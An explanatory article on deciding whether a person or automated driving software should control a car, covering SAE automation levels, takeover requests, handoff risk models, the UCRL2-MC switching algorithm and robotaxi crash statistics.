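# Deciding whether the human or the automated system should drive

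## Who can be in control of a car, and how control changes hands

Some cars can drive themselves for part of a journey and need a person for the rest. At each moment either the person or the software has control, and there must be a way to decide which. For example, a car may be driving itself along a motorway while the person in the driver's seat reads the news on the dashboard display. As fog thickens, the cameras detect the lane markings at shorter and shorter distances. The person could take the wheel, but has not looked at the road for ten minutes and would also have trouble seeing through the fog. The car could carry on, slow down, ask for help or stop.

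The *automated driver* is the software and sensors that steer, brake and accelerate when the person does not. A *handoff* is any transfer of control between the person and the automated driver, and a *takeover* is a handoff that gives control to the person. The *manager* is whatever decides which of them drives. In the fog, the manager must compare two drivers who are both getting worse, and switching between them is itself risky.

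### Who watches the road, and who acts on failure

What a person must do in an automated car depends on the level of automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, first issued a classification of these levels in 2014, and its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six. For most purposes, the levels differ in who must watch the road and who must act when something fails.

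| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Acting on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person |
| 1 | Software does one, person the other | Person | Person |
| 2 | Software | Person | Person |
| 3 | Software, in limited conditions | Software | Person, after a request |
| 4 | Software, in limited conditions | Software | Software |
| 5 | Software, wherever a person could drive | Software | Software |

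At Level 2, the car stays in its lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, while the driver supervises the whole time. George, Suryana and colleagues note in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) that most driving automation on sale works this way. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the SAE committee responsible for the levels, used General Motors' hands-free Super Cruise as her example in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). She explained that Super Cruise does not guarantee a warning when something goes wrong, so a camera watches the driver's face and the system switches itself off if the driver stops paying attention. A Level 2 car may therefore enter fog without warning that its cameras can't see well. The driver is responsible for noticing the fog and is not allowed to read the news while the system is on.

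At Level 3 the person may look away. SAE calls this person the "fallback-ready user", someone who is not driving but must resume when the car requests it. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), an earlier edition of the same document, gives the example of a car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams, reaches a crash scene it cannot handle, and requests that the person steer around it. The automated driver has to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. Wendling said in her interview with SAE International that a car cannot sensibly pass control to the person in the middle of an emergency, so the automated driver has to deal with everything urgent before handing over. In the fog, a Level 3 car therefore has to detect the problem while it can still drive safely for as long as the person needs to look up,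 understand the scene and take the wheel.

At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over. In another example from the 2016 edition, a Level 4 vehicle that suffers a failure in a city centre might switch on its hazard lights, pull onto the shoulder, park and call for assistance. Its designers may let a person take over instead, or may block that because a person who suddenly grabs the wheel can make a crash more likely. Newly Possible's plain-language glossary, *Driving Automation Definitions*, describes two kinds of trip that illustrate the difference between Level 3 and Level 4. On the first, you will need to drive, if prompted, "to maintain safety". On the second, you will need to do so "to reach your destination", so ignoring the prompt makes you late rather than putting you in danger.

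The person controlling a car does not have to be in it. Wendling described a driverless car that gets stuck behind a double-parked vehicle and signals a fleet operations centre. SAE counts the car as Level 3 if someone at the centre steers it past with a joystick, and as Level 4 if that person only sends instructions and the car steers itself.

No system had reached Level 5 by early 2026, according to *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a reference note from the Russian newspaper Kommersant. It dates the first Level 4 taxi service (Waymo's) to 2020 and the first Level 3 car on sale (Honda's) to 2021. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Yet carmakers are moving back towards Level 2. S&P Global, a market analysis firm, reports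 that BMW is discontinuing its Level 3 system in this year's revised 7 Series, expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same in two of its models, and forecasts much faster growth for what the industry calls "Level 2+". Wendling had rejected that label five years earlier, arguing that the person either must keep watching or need not, and that a car that drives itself "except sometimes it screws up" is a Level 2 car.

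A level of automation applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at several levels during a single trip. The level also describes the role that the design assigns to the person, regardless of what the person is doing. SAE International states that a driver who neglects the road still has the role of driver. The levels therefore specify who is supposed to act in fog, but not whether that person is able to. The boundaries between levels are not based on experiments, and Wendling called the scheme a convention that "could be other than it is".

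### What fog does to a car that works

When fog comes down, a car with no faults can still leave its *operational design domain*, the roads, speeds and weather in which its engineers designed the automated driver to work. The boundary can be quite specific. In a working draft of rules for automated vehicles, the European Commission (2021) listed limits that a description of operating conditions should state, including the minimum visibility in fog, the maximum rain, snowfall and wind, and the brightest and darkest light.

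In fog, an automated system may be able to delay handing control to the human, or avoid it altogether, by slowing down. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. It ties the highest speed at which such a system may operate to the weather and to what the sensors can currently detect, so the permitted speed falls as fog thickens.

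If slowing down is not enough, the car issues a *takeover request*, a signal that the person must resume driving. (The UN calls this a "transition demand" and SAE calls it a "request to intervene".) The UN separates planned events, such as a motorway exit where the person was always due to take over, from unplanned ones, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling off a lorry. This distinction affects *lead time*, the seconds between the request and the moment the person must be in control. The exit is known when the trip begins, so the car can issue the request at any point before it, but the car may detect a fog bank only when it comes within range of the cameras.

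If the person does not respond to a request to take over, the automated driver performs a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, a move to a safer state, usually a controlled stop. The UN distinguishes this from an emergency manoeuvre, such as swerving or braking hard to miss a stopped lorry, which is for an imminent collision that braking at less than 5 m/s² would not prevent.

SAE and the UN differ somewhat on what a Level 3 car must do when the person never responds to a request to take over. Wendling told SAE International that such a car may sometimes pull over by itself but cannot guarantee it, for instance when it fails on a bridge with no shoulder. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the counterpart of the SAE text, classes a stop in the lane as "failure mitigation". The UN requires a minimal risk manoeuvre whenever the driver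 fails to resume control, but it counts the car's own lane among the possible places to stop. A stop in the lane on that bridge can therefore satisfy the UN rule without meeting SAE's idea of a guaranteed safe state. "Minimal" risk means the lowest risk still available, which can be high. In fog, for example, a car stopped in a motorway lane is a hazard to everyone behind it.

### One driver at a time, or both at once

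A handoff presupposes that only one driver has control at a time, an arrangement engineers call *traded control*. The alternative is *shared control*, in which the person and the software act on the car together. Usage varies, and the introduction to *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, a survey by Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), uses the two terms the other way round.

George and colleagues built shared and traded control in a driving simulator with a motorised steering wheel. Under shared control, the software and the person could turn the wheel at the same time, and each felt the other's force. Under traded control, the software steered alone until the person applied more than 0.2 newton-metres of torque, a light tug, and then stopped steering. Once the person's torque had stayed below that threshold for more than a second, the software gradually took the steering back.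 In each automated trial, the software steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and only the person could prevent the crash. The 24 participants felt less understood by the car when its steering forces opposed theirs. They were students and researchers aged 23 to 36, and George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary evidence for their method of measurement and don't claim that they generalise to other drivers.

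A common way to write shared control is as a weighted average. In the notation of Wang and colleagues,

$$u_s = \lambda u_h + (1-\lambda)u_c,$$

where $u_h$ is the person's steering input, $u_c$ is the software's, $u_s$ is what reaches the wheels, and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the person has full control and at $\lambda = 0$ the software does. Traded control is the special case in which $\lambda$ may take only those two values, and a handoff is a jump from one to the other.

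Shared control can shift the weight gradually between the person's steering and the software's, so the person never has to go from reading to driving in one step. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which continuous force on the wheel worked better than switching abruptly between supervising and driving. But if a lorry has stopped ahead and the person steers ten degrees left while the software steers ten degrees right, averaging the two equally sends the car straight into it. Shared control also needs a person who is already steering, which a Level 3 car does not require. If the person has been reading on the motorway for the last ten minutes, control in the fog has to be traded, so that either the person or the software drives.

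### Three candidates for manager

The oldest arrangement is for the person to decide who drives. In SAE's table of roles, which Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* reproduces, the driver of a Level 2 car decides when to switch the system on and off, and the driver of a Level 3 car decides when it is appropriate to engage it. Under the UN regulation, the driver also activates the lane-keeping system and can override it at any time. This arrangement depends on the person watching the road. They can see fog far ahead and slow down before any sensor reports a problem, but they won't know there is a decision to make if they are reading.

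The car's own software can also decide who should drive. UN rules require it to monitor itself continuously for failures and for how far its sensors can detect, and it issues the takeover request. It has a good deal of information about the automated driver but often very little about the person. Leaving the design domain is evidence that the automated driver may do badly, but not that the person will do better. A tired person who looks up and sees only white through the windscreen may be the worse choice, even in conditions the software wasn't designed for.

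A separate program that monitors both drivers could make that comparison. It would choose a driver based on the visibility, the state of the sensors and some measure of the person's *readiness*, or how able the person is at that moment to resume driving safely. So far such programs exist mostly in simulations, where researchers have trained some of them by trial and error. They add another component that can be wrong, and they make blame harder to assign. George and colleagues start from the principle that it should be possible to trace responsibility for an automated system's behaviour to at least one human. If a program gives a person control on a foggy motorway and the person crashes, those who might be responsible include the person, the carmaker and whoever trained the program.

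Real cars mix these arrangements. Often the person turns on the automated driver, and the software later prompts them to take over. Software can begin steering as soon as it is switched on, provided the road is within its design domain, but a person taking over must first look up, understand the traffic and find the pedals. Automatic emergency braking is not a handoff in either direction. It acts only for a moment while the person keeps driving, so SAE International leaves it out of its automation levels.

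### The fog as a decision problem

Reinforcement learning is one way to set up the choice between the human and the automated system as a problem a computer can work on. In this method, a program tries out choices and receives numerical scores for the results.

The *state* describes the situation at one moment. In the fog, it might include the visibility in metres, the car's speed and who is driving. The *action* is the manager's choice of who drives for the next second, the person or the automated driver. The manager never steers. After each action, it receives a *reward*, a number the designer has assigned to the outcome, such as −100 for a collision, −1 for each handoff and 0 for everything else. An *episode* is one complete run, from the first mist until the car leaves the fog or crashes.

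A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, and a *switching policy* is one whose actions are choices of driver. "If visibility is below 80 metres, the person drives; otherwise, leave the current driver in place" is a switching policy, though perhaps a poor one. Policies compete on their *return*, the total reward over an episode:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The program looks for the policy with the highest average return.

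As an invented example, let $\gamma$ be 1, and let the penalty be 100 for a collision and 1 for a handoff. Under a policy that never hands over, the car crashes in 2 of every 100 fog banks, so the average return is −2. Under a policy that hands over once in every fog bank, the car crashes in 1 of every 200. Its average return is higher, at −1.5, with −1 from the handoff and −0.5 from the crashes. If the designer lowers the collision penalty to 50, the returns become −1 and −1.25. The policy that never hands over now has the higher return, although it leads to four times as many crashes and neither the road nor the drivers have changed.

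The usual mathematical model for this is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the rewards, and the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

The fog example breaks that condition if the designer leaves relevant information out of the state. The state "visibility 60 metres, person driving" describes both a person who has been driving for ten minutes and one who took over a second ago and is still working out which lane the car is in, though the second person runs a higher risk. The designer can fix this by adding the missing information to the state. The number of seconds since the handoff is easy to record. Readiness is harder, because the car cannot observe it directly and has to infer it from signs such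 as where the person is looking. Researchers call a problem with hidden information like this a *partially observable* Markov decision process, and the manager has to act on an estimate of the person's readiness.

The program finds a good policy by running many episodes and shifting towards the actions that led to higher returns. Some episodes must end in crashes for it to learn what leads to them, so researchers train such managers in simulation. The fog, the cameras and the person's reactions are all models there, and a policy that scores well because of an error in one of those models can fail on a road.

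## Comparing the risk of staying with the risk of switching

In the simplest version of the fog problem, the manager knows how dangerous each driver is and has one chance to switch. Let $p_M$ be the automated driver's chance of crashing in each kilometre of fog (M for machine), $p_H$ the person's, and $n$ the number of kilometres of fog ahead. A takeover adds a one-off chance of a crash, $q$, from the change of control itself, for example because the person jerks the steering wheel or takes a few seconds to notice a lorry ahead.

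If the automated driver carries on, the risk is about $np_M$. If the person takes over, it is about $q + np_H$. The takeover therefore lowers the total risk only if

$$n(p_M - p_H) > q.$$

As a made-up example, suppose the automated system crashes 4 times per million kilometres driven in fog, a person crashes 2 times, and each million takeovers cause 5 crashes. The person has 2 fewer crashes per million kilometres, so they must drive 2.5 km in fog to offset the risk of the takeover. If they have to hand control back when the fog ends, and that handoff is just as dangerous, the break-even distance doubles to 5 km.

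| Fog ahead | Automated driver carries on | Person takes over and keeps driving | Person takes over, then hands back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| 2.5 km | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| 5 km | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| 10 km | 40 | 25 | 30 |

*Crashes per million trips through the fog, from the invented numbers above.*

Handing control back to the software is probably less dangerous than taking over from it, because the software can steer as soon as someone switches it on. If so, the break-even distance is between 2.5 and 5 km.

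The break-even distance is $q/(p_M - p_H)$, so when the difference between the two risks is small, a small error in either one changes the distance a lot. If the person's true risk is 3 per million instead of 2, the distance goes from 2.5 km to 5 km. At 3.9 per million it is 50 km, and if the person is the worse driver, no distance is long enough. A real manager has to estimate these risks from sensor readings, crash records and signs of the person's attention, so it will often be unclear whether switching is safer. Not knowing the length of the fog is less of a problem. The saving grows in proportion to $n$, so for a single decision the manager can use the average length of fog banks on that road.

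### Why the safer driver should not always drive

The manager should not always give control to whichever driver is safer at the moment. Suppose, for example, that the fog comes in patches, so that a 10 km stretch alternates between a kilometre of clear air and a kilometre of fog. In the fog the risks are as before. In clear air the automated driver's risk is 1 per million and the person's is still 2. The automated driver starts in control.

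If the safer driver always drives, the driving itself contributes 15 crashes per million trips, the lowest possible, but switching control nine times adds 45, for a total of 60. That is more than twice the 25 crashes per million trips expected if the automated driver stays in control throughout, or if the person takes over once at the start and drives the whole way.

A good rule therefore keeps the current driver unless the other is safer by some margin. If conditions will last for $n$ kilometres and both handoffs are equally risky, a takeover is worthwhile when $p_M - p_H > q/n$, and handing back is worthwhile when $p_H - p_M > q/n$. With 2.5 km to go and the same $q$, the margin is 2 per million per kilometre in each direction. Engineers call this kind of gap *hysteresis*, and thermostats use it to avoid turning the heating on and off every few seconds.

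Two identical cars in the same fog, with equally capable people in them, may therefore rightly have different drivers if the person was already driving one and the automated system was driving the other. So a switching policy needs to account for who is driving now as well as road conditions.

### Stopping as a third choice

The car can also stop. Suppose that pulling onto the shoulder and waiting for the fog to clear carries a one-off risk of 12 crashes per million stops, also an invented number. If the person keeps driving after a takeover, the best choice is for the automated system to carry on when less than 2.5 km of fog remains, for the person to take over between 2.5 and 3.5 km, and for the car to stop for anything longer. Without the option to stop, a takeover was the best choice for every distance above 2.5 km.

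This result depends on the car having somewhere safe to stop. If it can only stop in the motorway lane, at a risk of 60 per million, the person should drive through any fog bank between 2.5 and 27.5 km long.

The option to stop matters most when the risk is high with either driver. In very dense fog, the risk might be 40 per million kilometres with the automated driver and 30 with the person. Over 10 km, a manager that can only choose between drivers would switch to the person, which lowers the risk from 400 to 305 in a million. Pulling over would lower it to 12. This comparison therefore includes stopping as an option from the start, not only as a fallback when a takeover request goes unanswered.

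A manager that considers only crashes will stop too often, since the way to minimize crashes is never to start the trip. The designer therefore has to include a penalty for delay. If that penalty is equivalent to a risk of 20 per million, the total for stopping on the shoulder is 32 per million, and the person should drive through fog banks up to 13.5 km long.

### From one decision to a sequence

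The break-even rule doesn't address when to switch. Suppose a takeover in clear air, a kilometre before the fog, adds only 3 crashes per million instead of 5. The person then also drives that clear kilometre, which adds 1 more crash per million than the automated driver would have. The total is 4, so it is better to switch early, even though the automated driver is still safer at that moment. The manager has to plan several steps ahead to find this solution.

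Balazadeh, De and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team*, set out a general way to do this. In their model, time runs in steps up to a horizon $L$. At step $t$ the road is in state $s_t$, and the manager looks at that state and at the previous driver, $d_{t-1}$, and chooses a driver $d_t$. That driver takes an action $a_t$, such as steering left. The total cost of a trip is

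$$\sum_{t=1}^{L} \left[ c_e(s_t, a_t) + c_c(d_t) + c_x(d_t, d_{t-1}) \right].$$

The *environment cost* $c_e$ covers what happens on the road, including collisions. The *control cost* $c_c$ is a charge for each step that a given driver is in control, which lets a designer limit how much work the person has to do. The *switching cost* $c_x$ is a charge for each handoff, and is zero if the driver stays the same. The manager tries to make the average total as low as possible. (These are costs, so lower is better, whereas a reward is better when it is higher.)

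The break-even rule is the special case in which the road never changes, the control cost is zero, and the other costs measure crash risk. We then compare $np_M$ with $q + np_H$ over $n$ steps, as before.

Balazadeh and colleagues call their model a *two-layer Markov decision process* because each step has two parts. In the switching layer, the manager chooses a driver $d$, and the driver takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $p_d(a \mid s)$. In the action layer, that action leads to the next state of the road, $s'$, with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$.

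A car steered left goes left whoever is steering, so a program can learn how the car responds to steering separately from how each driver steers. It can then use what it learned about the road while the software was driving to predict what will happen when the person drives, and what it learned in one car to predict what will happen in another. An ordinary Markov decision process would combine the two, and the program would learn only where the car tends to end up when a certain person drives in a certain state.

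### How the algorithm learns

If both sets of probabilities were known, the manager could calculate the best policy directly. A preprint of the same work, *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (2020), first considered the case where the person's behaviour is known. The published version does not require the behaviour of the drivers or the road to be known in advance. Its algorithm, UCRL2-MC, adapts UCRL2, a well-known general-purpose learning algorithm. "MC" stands for "multiple confidence sets", with one group for the drivers and another for the road. The algorithm repeats the following steps in every episode.

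1. **Count.** From all previous episodes, the program calculates how often each driver took each action in each state, and how often each action led to each next state. Where it has no data, it treats every possibility as equally likely.

2. **Allow for error.** Around each set of observed frequencies, the program draws a margin and considers every set of probabilities within it. The width of the margin is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, apart from a slowly growing logarithm, where $N$ is the number of observations. Halving the margin therefore takes about four times as much data.

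3. **Plan optimistically.** The program works backwards from the last step of the episode. For each state and current driver, it calculates the lowest total cost from there to the end, using the most favourable probabilities that the margins allow:

$$v_t(s,d) = \min_{d'} \Big[ c_c(d') + c_x(d',d) + \min_{p_{d'}} \sum_a p_{d'}(a \mid s) \Big( c_e(s,a) + \min_{p} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v_{t+1}(s',d') \Big) \Big]$$

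4. **Drive.** The manager follows the resulting policy for one episode while the drivers act and the road responds. The program adds what happened to its counts.

The inner minimisations in the third step are easy to compute. The program moves probability equal to half the margin from the worst outcomes to the best one. For example, if the person steered into the free lane in 70% of past cases and the margin is 0.2, the program plans as if they will do so with 80% probability.

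This optimism is meant to encourage exploration. The manager gives a generous estimate to a driver with a short record in some situation, so it tries that driver and collects data, and the margin shrinks. This is an efficient way to learn in a simulation, but on a real motorway it would mean putting a person in control in dense fog partly because nobody knows how well they drive in it. The method does not separately limit how dangerous its experiments may be.

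### What the regret bound promises

Balazadeh and colleagues measure the algorithm by its *regret*, the extra cost it runs up while learning compared with the best possible switching policy for the same drivers. After $K$ episodes of $L$ steps each, or $T = KL$ steps in total, the regret is

$$R(T) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( \text{expected cost of policy } k - \text{expected cost of the best policy} \right).$$

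They prove that, with high probability, the regret grows no faster than roughly $\sqrt{T}$. Quadrupling the number of episodes therefore doubles the bound on total regret (ignoring logarithms) and halves the bound on average regret per episode. In the long run, the manager does almost as well as if it had known everything from the start.

For a single pair of drivers, the guarantee is worse than the one for standard UCRL2. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and assuming there are fewer drivers than states, the two bounds are

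$$\text{UCRL2-MC: } L|S|\sqrt{|A|T} \qquad \text{UCRL2: } L|S|\sqrt{|D|T},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states, $|A|$ the number of actions and $|D|$ the number of drivers. UCRL2-MC has to learn how the road responds to each action, while UCRL2 only has to learn what happens under each driver, and there are usually more actions than drivers. With three actions and two drivers, the bound for UCRL2-MC is about 22% higher.

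The order reverses when many cars learn at once. The motivating example in the paper is a manufacturer that collects data from millions of drivers and wants a personal switching policy for each. Every person drives differently, so the program has to learn about each one separately, but they share the same roads. For $N$ pairs of drivers, the bounds become

$$\text{UCRL2-MC: } L|S|\sqrt{|A|NT} + NL\sqrt{|A||S||D|T} \qquad \text{UCRL2: } NL|S|\sqrt{|D|T}.$$

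The largest term in UCRL2-MC's bound grows with $\sqrt{N}$, while UCRL2's grows with $N$. In the driving simulation that Balazadeh and colleagues ran, with ten pairs of drivers, three actions and about 1,900 states, UCRL2-MC's bound is less than half of UCRL2's.

These bounds describe how regret grows but give very little information about its size. The proof assumes that each step has a cost of at most 1, so regret over 200,000 steps cannot exceed 200,000, whatever the manager does. For the single-pair driving test, which ran for that many steps, the formula gives about 14.5 million before including the constants and logarithms, which make it larger. The test would need more than a billion steps before the bound ruled anything out. Any confidence that the method works at a practical scale therefore has to come from the experiments.

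A system with low regret can also be unsafe. Regret compares the system with the best policy for these two drivers, and if both drivers are dangerous in fog, that policy is dangerous too. Every crash during learning adds to the regret, but the bound allows many crashes early on.

### The lane-driving simulation

To test the algorithm, Balazadeh and colleagues built a simple driving simulation, a grid with three lanes and endless rows. The car moves forward one row at a time, and whoever is driving can steer left, go straight or steer right. Each cell contains road, grass, a stone or a car, with probabilities that depend on the traffic.

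| Cell | Cost of driving onto it | Share with no traffic | Share in light traffic | Share in heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0 | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Grass | 2 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Stone | 4 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Car | 10 | 0% | 10% | 20% |

An episode lasts ten steps. The state consists of the traffic level, the cell the car is on and the three cells it could move to next. Traffic rarely changes from one row to the next, so an episode that starts in heavy traffic usually stays that way.

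The automated driver was a program trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on roads that started without traffic, so it met hardly any other cars. The "person" was also a program, which looked at the three cells ahead, estimated the cost of each with some random error, and moved to the one with the lowest estimate. In the test with one pair of drivers, the error had a spread of 2.

This way of simulating a person largely determines the result. If the spread is a standard deviation, the simulated person will prefer a given grass cell to a given road cell about one time in four, because their costs differ by only 2, but will prefer a car to a road cell only about once in 5,000 times. The simulated person therefore often drives onto grass but almost never into a car when a neighboring cell is free. The automated driver is close to perfect on an empty road but has had almost no practice with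 traffic. Balazadeh and colleagues gave the manager these two drivers with opposite strengths and tested whether it could learn those strengths from experience.

Over 20,000 episodes, the manager learned to use the automated driver when there was little traffic and to switch to the person as traffic increased. The researchers tested it with a switching cost of 0.1 and a charge of 0.2 for each step of human control, and again with both set to zero. With both at zero, the manager switched to the person more often in heavy traffic. Despite its weaker guarantee, UCRL2-MC had about the same regret as UCRL2. Either driver alone did worse in the long run, with regret rising linearly, because a fixed driver makes the same mistakes in every episode.

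The second test used ten pairs, each with the same automated driver and a different simulated person. The spread of the people's errors ranged from 0 to 4, so some were nearly perfect and others quite poor. The program kept separate records for each person and pooled what it learned about the road. After 5,000 episodes, its regret was much lower than that of UCRL2, which had to learn each pair from scratch. The program had the same advantage in RiverSwim, a standard reinforcement learning test problem unrelated to driving, with 3 to 10 pairs and with 100.

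Real steering allows far more than three actions, which could be a difficulty. When Balazadeh and colleagues raised the number of actions in RiverSwim from 2 to 16, UCRL2-MC's performance relative to UCRL2 worsened, though not dramatically. They suggest that what matters in practice is how many different actions the drivers actually use.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the downsides of switching than it might seem. The penalty for a handoff was 0.1, one hundredth of the penalty for a collision, while the penalty for human control was 0.2 at every step. Switching to the person for five steps and back added a penalty of 1.2, of which only 0.2 was for the handoffs. The penalty for the person's time therefore accounted for most of what kept the manager from using the person. The handoff penalty was also only a number added to the total, since the simulated person drove exactly as well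 in the step after a takeover as at any other time.

The car also had no way to stop. In heavy traffic, the three cells ahead of a car in the middle lane all contain cars about once every 125 rows, and a collision follows whoever is driving. A manager that could brake would avoid it. Only the controlled car moves in this world, and no human took part. Balazadeh and colleagues say a practical system might have to model the difference between human and machine reaction times, and they would like to see tests with real people.

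### When switching changes the driver

The main analysis assumes that a switch doesn't change how either driver behaves. This is false for a person who was reading a moment before taking over. Balazadeh and colleagues note that their proof still holds without the assumption, provided the program tracks each driver's behavior separately according to who was driving in the previous step. The program would then learn that people steer badly just after a takeover, and the environment cost would include the extra risk. A designer who had already set the switching cost to cover that risk would have to lower the switching cost to avoid counting the risk twice.

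But this correction covers only one step. If steps last one second and a person needs ten seconds to recover, the program will treat someone two seconds into a takeover as fully recovered. Adding the seconds since the handoff to the state, as in the fog example, would fix this but multiply the number of states by about ten. The leading term of the regret bound is proportional to the number of states, so the guarantee would be about ten times weaker.

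Drivers can also lose awareness during automated driving, which can significantly affect how ready they are to take over, as *When Context Dominates* (2026) notes in a review of earlier research. The longer the automated driver is in control, the larger $q$ may become, so a manager that delays a takeover can make it more dangerous. *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (2014) includes a similar effect in a switching model. In its example, the operator pays either full attention or none, and events such as a request for attention can move the operator from one state to the other. A manager using such a model could alert the person before deciding about the takeover.

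Another complication is that the person may not take over at all. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, include a probability $p$ that the person will actually step in when the automated system has not asked for help. The attempt has a cost whether or not it succeeds. In terms of the break-even rule, a single attempt is worthwhile only if

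$$n(p_M - p_H) > \frac{q}{p}.$$

If the person takes over only half the time, the break-even distance in the earlier invented example rises from 2.5 km to 5 km. In their model, a request from the automated system has a cost, $a$, but makes the transfer certain. When a takeover is worthwhile, making the request is better than waiting for the person to act unprompted if $(1-p)\Delta > a$, where $\Delta$ is the future cost that the person's control would save. The case for a request is therefore stronger when the person is less attentive.

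Banik and Hovakimyan tested their rule on a simulated drone that had to descend to a set height in three seconds. The human was a second controller, which corrected errors faster but at a higher cost, and the researchers wrote its attention levels by hand. Over 1,000 random starts, the rule had an average cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the human was always in control and 45.6 when the automated controller was. These are savings of 6% and 11%. (The paper's conclusion claims 35% and 47%, which its own results table contradicts.)

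A simpler rule did worst, at 55.3. It gave control to the human whenever the drone's error went above a fixed limit, and took it back when the error fell below that limit. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest that a rule like this causes unnecessary switches. But this one switched only 0.92 times per run on average, about half as often as their own rule, so the number of switches can't explain the result. The timing of the switches is a more likely cause, because much of the cost is already unavoidable by the time the error is large.

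Provan and Sohége (2018) had a similar result in *Comparison of Control and Cooperation Frameworks for Blended Autonomy*, using a simulation of a car changing lanes. They represented a driver who had fallen asleep by having the human controller produce no output. One of their rules left control with the human until the car's path, predicted at most 0.3 seconds ahead, showed trouble. Under this rule, the car followed the intended path very poorly. They assume this was because it was already in a bad position when the software took over.

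Both results favour comparing future costs over reacting to present errors, but they come from simulated humans with simple behaviour. Banik and Hovakimyan applied an earlier form of their method, *Flip Co-op* (2025), to a vehicle following a path, where the best strategy also varied with the probability that the human would act.

All of these models treat a handoff as instantaneous. In *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover*, Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi (2025) transferred control gradually, at a pace that depended on how well the driver was following the intended path. When people tested this in a standard lane change, the cars strayed less from the path and the drivers made less effort than with conventional transitions. So $q$ depends partly on how the transfer is designed, and a better transfer would make takeovers worthwhile over shorter distances. Gradual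 transfer does require the system to share control for a while with a person who has already begun to steer.

The automated driver can change too. In the lane-driving simulation, it had learned to drive as if it would always be in control. *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage* (2021) trains the automated driver and the manager together, so that the driver can specialise in the situations it will face. An automated driver that will never drive in heavy traffic doesn't need to be good at it, but it would then be a poor fallback if the person failed to respond.

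The automated system can also learn from a takeover. In *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023), a robot learns from the episodes in which a human controls it, and the manager weighs the human's time against the effort of rescuing the robot after a failure. Each takeover may then lower $p_M$ on later trips. This may make a takeover worthwhile over the next hundred fog banks even if it isn't for the 2 km of fog ahead, though the person in the car would be bearing the risk for the benefit of later passengers.

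While one driver is in control, the manager also gets no new evidence of how well the other would drive. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) addresses this problem in forecasting, where a program chooses among experts whose accuracy changes over time. The program updates its estimates for all the experts, including those it did not consult. A car would need a similar way to update its estimate of a person who last drove an hour ago and has since become tired.

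The cost of switching may also depend on what else the person is doing. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a language model either answers a question itself or passes it to a human expert, and the cost of passing it on depends on how busy the experts are. The study doesn't involve cars, but a fleet operations centre faces the same problem. If one operator looks after twenty driverless cars and fog covers the city, the first car to ask for help may get it at once, while the twentieth has to wait. A fixed switching cost would not reflect this difference.

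## Estimating which driver is less likely to crash

The break-even rule requires a crash risk for each driver, and the figures used so far were invented. Real ones are hard to obtain because the manager needs an estimate of how likely each driver is to crash on this road, in this weather, within the next minute or so. Most crash statistics are averages over many drivers and roads and a year of weather. Automated cars could crash less than people overall and still be the wrong choice for the next 2 km of fog.

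### Driverless taxis compared with people

The most direct evidence on average crash rates comes from robotaxis. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. The IIHS is a US nonprofit funded by car insurers.

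Most of the work went into counting the same kind of crash for automated cars and human drivers. Until 2025, companies testing automated cars had to report almost any contact to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. People leave around half of all crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Teoh and colleagues first removed duplicates, which reduced 1,692 company reports to 977 incidents. They then dropped incidents that were not real crashes, happened off public roads or involved a person driving, which left 736. They read the company's description of each and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no famous name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, or 22%, and counted every "maybe"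 as a "yes". Of the 159, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

Those Waymo cars covered about 50 million miles and had 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
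| Hitting another car from behind | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
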